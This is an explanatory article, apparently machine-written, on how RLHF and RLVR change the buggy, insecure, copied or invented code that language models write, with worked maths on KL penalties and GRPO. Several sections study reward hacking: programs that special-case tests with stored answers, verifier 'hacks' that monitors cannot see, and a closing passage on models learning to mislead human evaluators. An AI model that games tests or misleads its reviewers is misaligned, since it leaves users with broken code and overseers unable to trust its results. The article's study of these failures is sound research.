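# How RLHF and RLVR Suppress Unwanted Code Outputs in Language Models

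## What unwanted code does a language model write before reinforcement learning?

A code language model is a neural network that writes computer programs. It first learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text and source code, much of it from public repositories. A model with only this training is a base code model. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant. Two of their methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's judgements, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program such as a test suite computes the reward. Both make some of the base model's unwanted code outputs rarer. An unwanted code output is code that the user or developer would reject if they understood it, because it is wrong, insecure, copied, harmful or written to fool a test.

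### Next-token prediction

A language model handles code as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the basic training task. At every position in a training file, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To generate code, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

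In this procedure, a line of code shapes the model in the same way whether or not it contains an error. Careless code in a file tends to be followed by more careless code, so a model predicts the file better if it adjusts its probabilities to the quality of the preceding lines. It makes the same adjustment when a programmer supplies the opening lines, and therefore continues sloppy code with more sloppy code.

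In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) predicted that Codex would complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, whether or not it could write anything better. Codex is a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. It counts as a base code model because it had no training on instructions or rewards.

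Later experiments changed the context and found that the output changed with it. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) gave code models snippets from an outdated version of a repository, and the models wrote calls that no longer fitted the current version. Without any snippets, the models mostly produced neither the old form nor the new one, which suggests that the outdated calls came from the context. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), four base models wrote vulnerable code in 3.6 to 4.7 per cent of completions on ordinary tasks, and in 77.4 to 92.3 per cent when the context contained an insecure instruction. A few lines of poor code would probably raise the rate less than an explicit instruction does.

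### The kinds of unwanted output

The most obvious fault is a functional bug, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues asked the largest Codex model for a function that adds 3 to `y`, subtracts 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returns the product of all four numbers. The model's code never changed `w`, and it returned the product of only two numbers. In a set of artificial string-editing problems, each additional step in the description cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

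Some of the bugs that language models write repeat mistakes programmers have already made. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 bugs that developers of Java projects had introduced and later fixed. They gave seven models the code above each faulty line and compared the next line each model wrote with the bug and the fix. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the fix and 149 that were closer to the bug. CodeLlama-13B, a base model, wrote 133 lines closer to the fix and 147 closer to the bug, 42 of which matched the bug exactly. The researchers compared the lines by textual similarity because single lines cannot run on their own, and nearly half of CodeLlama's lines resembled neither version. Still, CodeLlama reproduced the correct line exactly in only 10 per cent of these places, compared with 26 per cent for comparable lines with no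 history of bugs.

A program with a security vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, often works normally. When Chen and colleagues prompted Codex to create encryption keys, a significant fraction of its code used clearly insecure settings, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Ordinary tests would not catch this, because short keys encrypt and decrypt as correctly as long ones.

Models also invent functions and packages. Codex sometimes called functions that existed nowhere in the codebase. An invented package is a software library that the code tries to install or import although nobody has published it. This is more dangerous, because an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes what happened when Llama-3.1-8B was asked for Python packages that work with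 the tools of the weather centre ECMWF. The answer mixed real packages, such as `cffi` and `iris`, with `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist as Python packages. Later training does not fully remove the fault. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the package mentions from five recent commercial and open models were invented.

Base models can also reproduce passages of their training data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that licence notices were the most frequently memorised kind of snippet by a wide margin. Estimates of how often models copy depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Chen and colleagues cited a study in which fewer than 0.1 per cent of Codex's outputs matched training code. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi instead tried to elicit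 copies by giving the base model StarCoder2-15B the beginnings of passages from its own Java training data. The model produced the correct continuation for 54.9 per cent of them. They had chosen passages with more than three duplicates in that data, which models memorise most readily, so the figure does not estimate how often models copy in everyday use.

A search for matching text also misses some copies. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) ran functions from the training data and four models' versions of them on the same inputs, then compared their behaviour. To rule out functions that any competent model would write, they discarded cases in which a checkpoint from before the training on that data behaved the same way. The models reproduced the logic of 0.3 to 3.4 per cent of the functions in different wording, and copied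 0.3 to 1.0 per cent almost verbatim. The sample contained only functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect, so these rates do not describe all code.

Source files contain human language too, and models learn its prejudices. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's comments about Islam used the words "terrorist" and "violent" more often than its comments about other religions did. The code itself can also be biased. When given the start of a function called `race`, Codex often wrote code that sorted people into a few mutually exclusive categories, in some cases only "white", "black" and "none".

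Harmful code written on request differs from other faults because the user may want it even though the developer does not. Codex readily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory and its subdirectories, a component of ransomware, but struggled to produce code for database attacks. Next-token training does not specifically teach a model to refuse such requests, since a request in a comment is just more text to continue. Research outside code suggests that the choice of training text affects how often models comply. In tests for *Safety Pretraining* (2025), base models completed unsafe prompts significantly less often when their developers had built safety into the first stage of training.

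The last kind of unwanted code is incomplete work, such as a function that ends in a "to do" comment or one that handles the easy case and skips the rest. Public repositories contain many unfinished files for a base model to imitate. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained to describe code often left out an important detail, and one of its descriptions read "I just found this function online". Base models also write too much. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of code completion in the language Pharo, found that most of the base models' answers continued past the intended end with extra code.

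### The Codex experiment of 2021

Chen and colleagues directly tested their prediction about confused code. They used HumanEval, their own benchmark of short Python problems, each with a written description, a reference solution and tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug of a kind that is common on GitHub and usually lets the program run. In one problem, the task was to list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. The buggy solution worked when the first planet was nearer the Sun, but given Earth and then Mercury, it returned an empty list instead of Venus.

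The researchers gave Codex three solved problems followed by the description of a new one. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. For comparison, the researchers also ran prompts with no solved problems. In some prompts they added a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". They tested every model size on 158 problems and never included a problem among its own examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting that keeps the output close to the model's most probable choices.

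Codex models wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples in the prompt, the models did significantly worse than with correct ones. The Codex paper plots the gap as curves but does not give a figure for it.

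This pattern fits the account of next-token prediction given above, in which a larger model is better at predicting how code continues, including bad code. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that buggy prompts hurt performance largely because they were unusual, since the GitHub data contained plenty of poor code and the bugs were designed to resemble it. Larger models should also cope better with unusual input, but here they fell further below their own best performance.

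The experiment is now dated. The largest Codex model solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, while the 2025 survey puts later models above 95 per cent. Those models have had kinds of training that Codex lacked, so the trend with size is no guide to them. Even so, the four recent models tested in *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) still frequently carried over bugs when asked to adapt existing code. Instructions can also still have little effect. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that telling models to guard against overflow made no measurable difference to their memory-allocation code, perhaps because most C code online has no such guard.

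### Inability and misalignment

Chen and colleagues drew a distinction between incompetence and misalignment from the experiment. A model is incompetent at a task if it fails because it lacks the ability. It is misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, even though it is able to produce the preferred output and to tell which of the two the user wants in a given situation. A model counts as having an ability if a better prompt, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, is enough to bring it out.

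The buggy-prompt experiment is good evidence for the first condition, because the same model wrote better code when the prompt contained correct examples. The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because the authors assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

Weak encryption keys look like misalignment. Chen and colleagues found no robust trend in how often models produced them across a tenfold range of parameters, as one would expect if ability were not the obstacle. Specifying a 2048-bit key is also no harder than specifying a 1024-bit one. Short keys appear in old code, and the model continues the pattern.

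*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that larger models invent a smaller share of package names. The share falls from 39.2 to 20.9 per cent between a small and a larger DeepSeek model, and from 47.9 to 27.6 per cent in the Qwen family. This suggests that missing knowledge is a cause, since larger models can store more. But Llama's answer about weather tools included real packages as well as false ones, so ignorance of the subject cannot be the whole explanation. A developer can hope to fix the keys by making a choice the model already has more probable, but a model that has no record of which packages exist needs that information from another source.

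### Do base models favour vulnerable code?

Researchers can sample the code a model writes in response to particular prompts and, if the model is open, also compute the probability it assigns to any given piece of code. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that six base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters assign to code before and after the fix for 2,422 real vulnerabilities. It reports a bias towards insecure code in about 92 per cent of cases.

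That figure counts every pair in which at least one of three measures favours the vulnerable version. The models gave the vulnerable version a higher total probability in about 85 per cent of pairs, but they gave the secure version a higher average probability per token in about 75 per cent. The third measure, how certain the model is about each next token, also favoured the secure version in about three quarters of pairs.

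Length explains much of the disagreement. The total probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it, and the fixed versions were longer by 71 to 136 tokens on average. In about 60 per cent of pairs, the secure version had a higher probability per token but a lower total probability, which is possible only if it is longer. Melo and colleagues answer that the size of the length difference barely correlates with which version wins. But that check doesn't remove the disadvantage the fixed versions have from being longer to begin with. They also argue that total probability decides which version the model will write. This is doubtful, because a model generates one token at a time, and which version it writes depends on the token it generates where the two first differ.

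In one of the study's examples, a vulnerability in the numerical library NumPy, the vulnerable and fixed code are the same length because the fix only moves a size check ahead of the code it should protect. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gave the vulnerable order a total probability about 135 times that of the safe one. One example cannot establish a general bias, though. The safer reading of the study is that base models do not reliably assign higher probability to secure code, and that code with a missing check has an advantage in total probability simply because it is shorter.

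### Three kinds of further training

Chen and colleagues suggested several remedies. Developers could remove buggy and insecure code from the training data, or label the data by quality and then ask the model for high-quality code. They could fine-tune on good code, although automatic analysis might have to select it because people find bug-free code so hard to write. They could also use RLHF, with human labellers using automated tests to help them judge whether code was correct and helpful. The three methods that follow use elements of these proposals.

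Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on examples of the desired output. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and better collection of examples, which provides no direct signal about what to avoid. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on correctly implemented functions from programming contests and open-source projects, the share of HumanEval problems that the largest model solved on the first attempt rose from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent.

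In RLHF, people compare answers written by the code model. Nobody can read every answer that training requires, so developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then scores many more of the code model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the code model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. RLHF can improve qualities that are hard to define, such as clarity or the politeness of a refusal, but only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice them.

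RLVR keeps the cycle of attempt and reward but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the output. For code, the verifier usually runs the answer against a set of tests and returns a high reward if it passes. It can do this millions of times, and how right the code looks doesn't affect the reward. The verifier rewards whatever the tests measure, so the short encryption key would pass unless somebody had written a test for key length.

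### Suppression, masking and removal

Suppression means that a behaviour appears less often after training, whatever has happened inside the model, so it can be either masking or removal. Masking is suppression that fails in a new context, with more sampling or after a little further training. If the behaviour stays suppressed under all of those tests and would return only if the model relearned it, it has been removed.

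Suppose a model that used to write short encryption keys now writes long ones in response to ordinary requests. Training has suppressed the short keys. If they return when the prompt contains an old file full of them, or once in ten thousand samples, or after brief fine-tuning on unrelated code, the training has only masked them. Researchers often don't test whether suppressed outputs can return. When Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B on 20,000 fresh Java files, the share of old training passages they could extract dropped from 54.9 to 23.5 per cent. This is substantial suppression, but a lower extraction rate alone doesn't show which passages the model has lost and which it would still produce with a different prompt.

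## How do the two kinds of training change what a model is likely to write?

RLHF and RLVR both move probability from a model's low-scoring answers to its high-scoring ones. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the two methods share a standard objective and differ only in where the reward comes from. The reward source determines which outputs score badly, and training suppresses those outputs to a degree set by the shared objective.

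### RLHF step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using what became the usual procedure. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Reinforcement learning then started from this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

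The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Two equal scores predict an even split and cost 0.69. A gap of 2 in favour of the winner predicts an 88 per cent chance of that choice and costs only 0.13, while the same gap in favour of the loser costs 2.13. If people choose one kind of program over another in 60 per cent of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.6/0.4),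 or about 0.41. If they can't tell the two kinds apart and choose at random, the best gap is zero.

In the last stage, the policy answers new prompts that need no human labels, and the reward model scores the answers. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains another network to predict the reward the policy can expect. PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its reward beats the prediction and less probable if it falls short. The reward at this stage has a penalty built in:

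r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting policy. The average of the log ratio over the current policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that change.

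Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited range of answers and may give meaningless scores to anything unlike them. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the samples the reward model was trained on. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes how a policy can otherwise degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward.

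*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) applies the same stages to a model that completes code in an editor. The reward model gives positive scores to completions that people rate as good and negative scores to those they rate as bad. Users also show their judgement as they work, by pressing Tab to accept a suggestion or typing something else. Their approval can depend on readability, comments and whether the suggestion stops at a natural place. Standard benchmarks, which test whether code works, may capture none of these.

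### RLVR step by step

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used RLVR to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. In each round, the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each.

In 1,000 of the 1,700 tasks, the model had to change a real repository. One set of tests, hidden from the model, checked the requested behaviour, and another checked that existing behaviour still worked. The reward was the fraction of tests in the first set that passed, or zero if any test in the second set failed. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 tests for requested behaviour and broke nothing earned 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one of 100 existing behaviours earned zero.

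The next step converts rewards into changes to the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, as a cheaper alternative to PPO. It needs no network to predict the expected reward, because it uses the average reward of the group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

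Suppose two programs in a group of eight pass and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each passing program an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a pass is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. A program that is the only one to pass gets 2.65, and one that is the only one to fail gets −2.65. GRPO thus gives the rarer result in a group the larger advantage, positive or negative, even when a program passes for the wrong reason.

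Training then makes every token more likely in a program with a positive advantage and less likely in a program with a negative one. A clipping rule keeps each update small. At the usual setting, changing a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent from its value when the policy wrote the program does not improve the objective any further.

In the basic version of GRPO, all the tokens of a program share one advantage. If a program that creates an encryption key passes its tests, the line that sets a short key gets the same push as the lines that made the program work. If key length doesn't affect the test results, these pushes tend to cancel over many samples, because short keys appear about as often in failing programs as in passing ones.

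GRPO doesn't require a verifier. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model on mathematics problems. Mehta and colleagues combined tests with GSPO, a close variant that computes advantages in the same way.

### The optimum of the shared objective

Ignoring the details of the algorithms, it is possible to work out which policy the KL-penalised objective favours. For a single prompt, the objective is

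J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where each sum runs over all possible outputs. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting policy. The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation, which adds a multiplier λ to enforce that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

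r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the new probabilities, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by Z. The formula therefore suits a reward model whose training determines only the differences between scores.

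Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that no other policy does as well as π*. The objective equals β(log Z − KL(π‖π*)). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory in the 2000s and notes that physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs the model could already write.

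### Five programs under two rewards

Suppose a model responds to a task with one of five kinds of program. It writes a correct and secure program 40 per cent of the time and one that passes the tests but has a security hole 30 per cent of the time. Another 18 per cent are visibly broken, and 10 per cent look right but fail a test that human reviewers never see. The last 2 per cent special-case the tests, meaning they recognise the test inputs and return stored answers instead of solving the problem.

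If an accepted program earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, with β = 0.25, the formula multiplies the old probability of each accepted program by exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6, leaves the others alone, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The tests and the reviewers who read the code both accept the secure program and the insecure one. The tests also accept the program that special-cases them. Reviewers reject that program because they notice its stored answers, but they accept the one that looks right.

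| Program | Before training | Tests set the reward | Reviewers set the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure | 40% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| Passes the tests but insecure | 30% | 41.4% | 37.3% |
| Visibly broken | 18% | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Looks right but fails a test | 10% | 0.25% | 12.4% |
| Special-cases the tests | 2% | 2.8% | 0.05% |

Both rewards nearly eliminate visibly broken code, but neither takes its probability to zero. Training multiplies the program's original probability by a finite exponential, so a positive probability stays positive. This happens because the KL penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so restoring a trace of the broken program always reduces the penalty more than it reduces the reward. After training on tests, the model would still write a visibly broken program about once in 220 attempts. With β = 0.1, the rate falls to about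 once in 88,000.

The effect of a given β also depends on how often the model passes before training. Dymetman gives the formula for pass/fail rewards. If the starting policy passes with probability p, the optimum passes with probability p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β)). In the example, the pass rate rises from 72 to 99.3 per cent. With the same β, a model that starts at 10 per cent reaches 86 per cent, but one that starts at 1 per cent reaches only about 36 per cent, because the penalty for abandoning nearly everything it used to write would exceed the gain in reward.

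Training does not change the relative odds of outputs that earn equal reward. The model wrote four secure programs for every three insecure ones before training, and it keeps that ratio under either reward. But insecure programs still become more common, rising from 30 to 41.4 per cent of outputs when the tests set the reward, because they gain some of the probability that failing programs lose. A developer who measured only the pass rate would see a large improvement and miss the increase of more than a third in insecure programs.

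Each method therefore fails to suppress faults that don't affect its reward. Training on tests suppresses the program that looks right but fails, and makes the program that special-cases the tests more frequent. Training on reviewers' judgements has the opposite effect on both. If developers added checks so that only the correct and secure program earned the reward, that program would rise to 97.3 per cent and the insecure one would fall to 1.3 per cent.

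Real reward models give graded scores, and small differences in preference can have large effects. The difference between two programs' scores represents the log odds that people prefer one to the other. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the ratio of the programs' probabilities by those odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 4 here. Suppose reviewers notice the security hole in one comparison out of ten and otherwise choose at random. They then prefer the secure program 55 per cent of the time, and the ratio of its probability to the insecure program's rises from 4:3 to about 3:1. Training amplifies superficial preferences in the same way. If reviewers choose heavily commented code in 60 per cent of comparisons, whatever its quality, the odds that the model writes such code rise fivefold.

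### The gap between a reward and what it stands for

A reward stands in for something that developers cannot measure directly, such as whether a program does its job. In RLHF, a bad program can earn a high score because people overlook the fault or because the reward model mispredicts what people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and that a reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group almost as well, with 70 per cent accuracy. But most of those tasks involved ordinary text, and people can agree that one program looks better than another even if it does not work.

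RLVR does not require predicting people's choices, but code can still pass the tests without being correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. The RLVR objective is the total probability of acceptance, so it does not depend on how that total divides between correct answers and hacks. If acceptance rises from 80 to 90 per cent while the share of hacks among accepted answers rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the reward goes up but the rate of correct answers falls from 72 to 67.5 per cent.

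In the five-program example, training can't raise the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted programs that special-case the tests. It stays at 2.8 per cent because the formula treats each program's probability as something training can set separately. In a real model, all outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one program more probable also affects others. Moya and colleagues model training as a continuous flow of exact updates and work out when the hacked share grows.

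They find that hacks already among the rewarded answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly the more common they are. A second effect can raise or lower the share of hacks, depending on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, a model might learn to make better use of the sample inputs in a task description. This could help it write correct programs, but it might help even more with programs that store the answers to those inputs. The share of hacks would then grow even though the reward does not favour hacks over correct answers. If the changes work against hacks strongly enough, the share shrinks instead.

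Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record. They compare two situations with the same verifier: in one, every accepted program is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The model writes the same programs, receives the same rewards and undergoes the same updates in both, so no monitor that relies on this record can tell them apart. A KL penalty doesn't help, because it limits how much the model changes without distinguishing correct answers from hacks.

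The proof applies only if the monitor has no other knowledge of what counts as correct. A person who reads the logged programs can often recognise a list of stored answers, but that person is using judgement the verifier lacked. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. When they trained a language model against a flawed verifier, the model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some of its answers reversed the decline.

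### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent RLVR runs set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Mehta and colleagues trained on code without the penalty, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also omits it, citing recent practice. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models on mathematics, treats the penalty as unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can end up far from where it started. Verifiers also remove one reason for the penalty, because a test suite runs unfamiliar programs the same way it runs ordinary ones, while a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

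The formula for the optimum no longer applies, because it would require dividing by zero. Dymetman shows that the objective has no single best policy in this case. Every policy that always passes the tests gets the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among passing programs. In the example, a model that wrote only stored answers to the tests would score as well as one that wrote only correct and secure code.

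Which of these policies training reaches depends on how it updates the model. Suppose each of the five programs had its own adjustable score, and a softmax function converted the scores into probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward would change each score at a rate equal to the program's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The secure program's score would at first rise 20 times as fast as that of the program with stored answers, because the model writes it 20 times as often. Common passing programs would therefore become even more likely relative to rare ones. On a harder task, where the model found shortcuts more often than solutions, the shortcuts would become more likely relative to the solutions.

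*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that a KL penalty merely opposes it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies verifiers that make mistakes. In its model, any positive KL penalty lets the share of bad outputs settle at an intermediate level. Without the penalty, training either eliminates bad outputs or lets them take over.

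Dropping the penalty also removes the limit on how rare a rejected program can become. Its probability never reaches zero, because a softmax gives every token some chance, but it can keep falling for as long as training continues to sample and penalise the program. Clipping doesn't set such a limit, because it measures each change from the policy that wrote the latest samples, so small changes can add up. Even in runs that keep the penalty, its reference point can move, as in one version of the procedure in *DeepSeekMath* that periodically replaces the starting policy with the current one. If two such rounds each reached the optimum for the same rewards, they would have the same effect as one round with half the β. In the example, visibly broken code would then fall to about one program in 12,000.

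A very weak penalty can also fail to preserve the odds between acceptable programs. Dymetman shows this with three-symbol sequences that a verifier accepts if the first and last symbols match. The policy could base each symbol only on the one before it, so it could not represent the optimum, which is a reweighted version of the starting policy. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on three of the nine acceptable sequences, and with β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on just one. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a tendency, not a certainty. The example still shows that equal rewards preserve the variety of a model's code only if the model can represent the optimum and training can find it.

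### Groups without a learning signal

The formula for the optimum covers every possible program, but GRPO compares only the programs in its sample. If all eight programs in a group pass, or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the policy, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts. That penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, including its faults.

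Groups often give no signal. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens to a group of eight with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, where q is the probability that each program passes. At a pass rate of 10 per cent, 43 per cent of groups give no signal, and at 5 per cent the figure is 66 per cent, so the model learns less from each attempt as tasks get harder. Very easy tasks have the same problem. Once the model in the five-program example passes 99.3 per cent of the time, about 94 per cent of its groups contain no failure, so the remaining faults rarely appear in training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that developers can miss the problem because the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates stop working.

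One remedy is to draw more samples for each question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, which at a 5 per cent pass rate would reduce the share of groups that give no training signal, because all their answers have the same result, to about 4 per cent. *DAPO* instead discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The filter makes each update more useful, but the model still learns nothing from a task on which every sample fails.

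Partial credit can rank programs even when none of them passes every check, which is partly why Mehta and colleagues chose their reward. But it separates finished programs from nearly finished ones less sharply than a pass/fail reward does. Under the KL formula with β = 0.25, a program that met 11 of 12 requirements would keep about 72 per cent of the weight of a complete one with partial credit, compared with less than 2 per cent under a pass/fail reward. Their run had no KL penalty, so these figures don't describe its outcome, but their reward has the same small gap between meeting 11 requirements and meeting 12.

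A fault is hardest to train away when it appears in every sample. Suppose a developer adds a test for the length of encryption keys to a pass/fail suite, and the model writes a long enough key only once in a thousand attempts. In more than 99 per cent of groups of eight, all eight programs would fail. The test would correctly identify the fault, but GRPO would have no better program to favour in those groups. For the same reason, GRPO can fail to correct a model organism whose fault appears in nearly everything it writes.

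Changing what a model samples during training can help it learn solutions it would otherwise rarely produce. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7 billion parameters to solve problems in Q, a language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. Before reinforcement learning, only 3.1 per cent of its programs were valid Q and none solved a problem. The researchers sampled eight programs per problem and gave partial credit for each test passed, plus a large bonus for passing them all. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of valid programs to 89.1 per cent, but only 5.0 per cent solved the problem. They then repeated the training with solved examples in half of the prompts at the start, and reduced that share to zero by the end. In tests without examples, this model wrote fewer valid programs, 80.9 per cent, but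 solved 26.3 per cent of the problems.

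## What does RLHF change in the code a model writes?

Researchers tested the effect of RLHF on code in two early experiments. In the first, from 2022, the feedback had almost nothing to do with code. In the second, from 2024, the reward imitated the judgements of hurried reviewers. Developers now use human judgement mostly to supplement tests.

### Feedback on conversation, tested on code

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked whether training on ordinary conversation would damage a model's programming ability. They started from models already fine-tuned on Python from GitHub. The reward model learned from comparisons made by crowdworkers, who talked with language models and picked the more helpful of two replies or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The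 workers weren't asked to test programming and most of them probably knew little about it, so the comparisons contained hardly any code.

After RLHF, the smaller models solved fewer HumanEval problems and the larger ones solved more. These results appear only as a plot, which omits the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable. The researchers also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests, for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which could lower pass@k when k is large. The researchers tried ten sampling settings for the model before and after RLHF and compared the best results from each version. The RLHF version did better at every k they tried, from 1 to 100.

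The gain from RLHF was modest, and a prompt containing a couple of code examples improved the base code model slightly more. This suggests that RLHF drew on ability the model already had. Bai and colleagues presumed that RLHF had made the models better at following instructions in general.

They also put buggy code in the prompt, as Chen and colleagues had done with Codex. The RLHF models then did no better than the base code models they had started from, even with the best sampling settings. They still tended to continue bad code with more bad code. The reward did little to discourage this, because the feedback contained hardly any examples of people preferring a corrected program to a buggy one. The experiment shows that training a model to be helpful in conversation does not automatically fix this fault, but it leaves open whether training on programmers' comparisons of code would.

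### Programs that misled their evaluators

Two years later, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when people judge code they can't fully check. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, on solutions from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it with PPO and compared the programs it wrote before and after PPO.

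The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had often judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers imitated this by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many of the initial model's programs passed it. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

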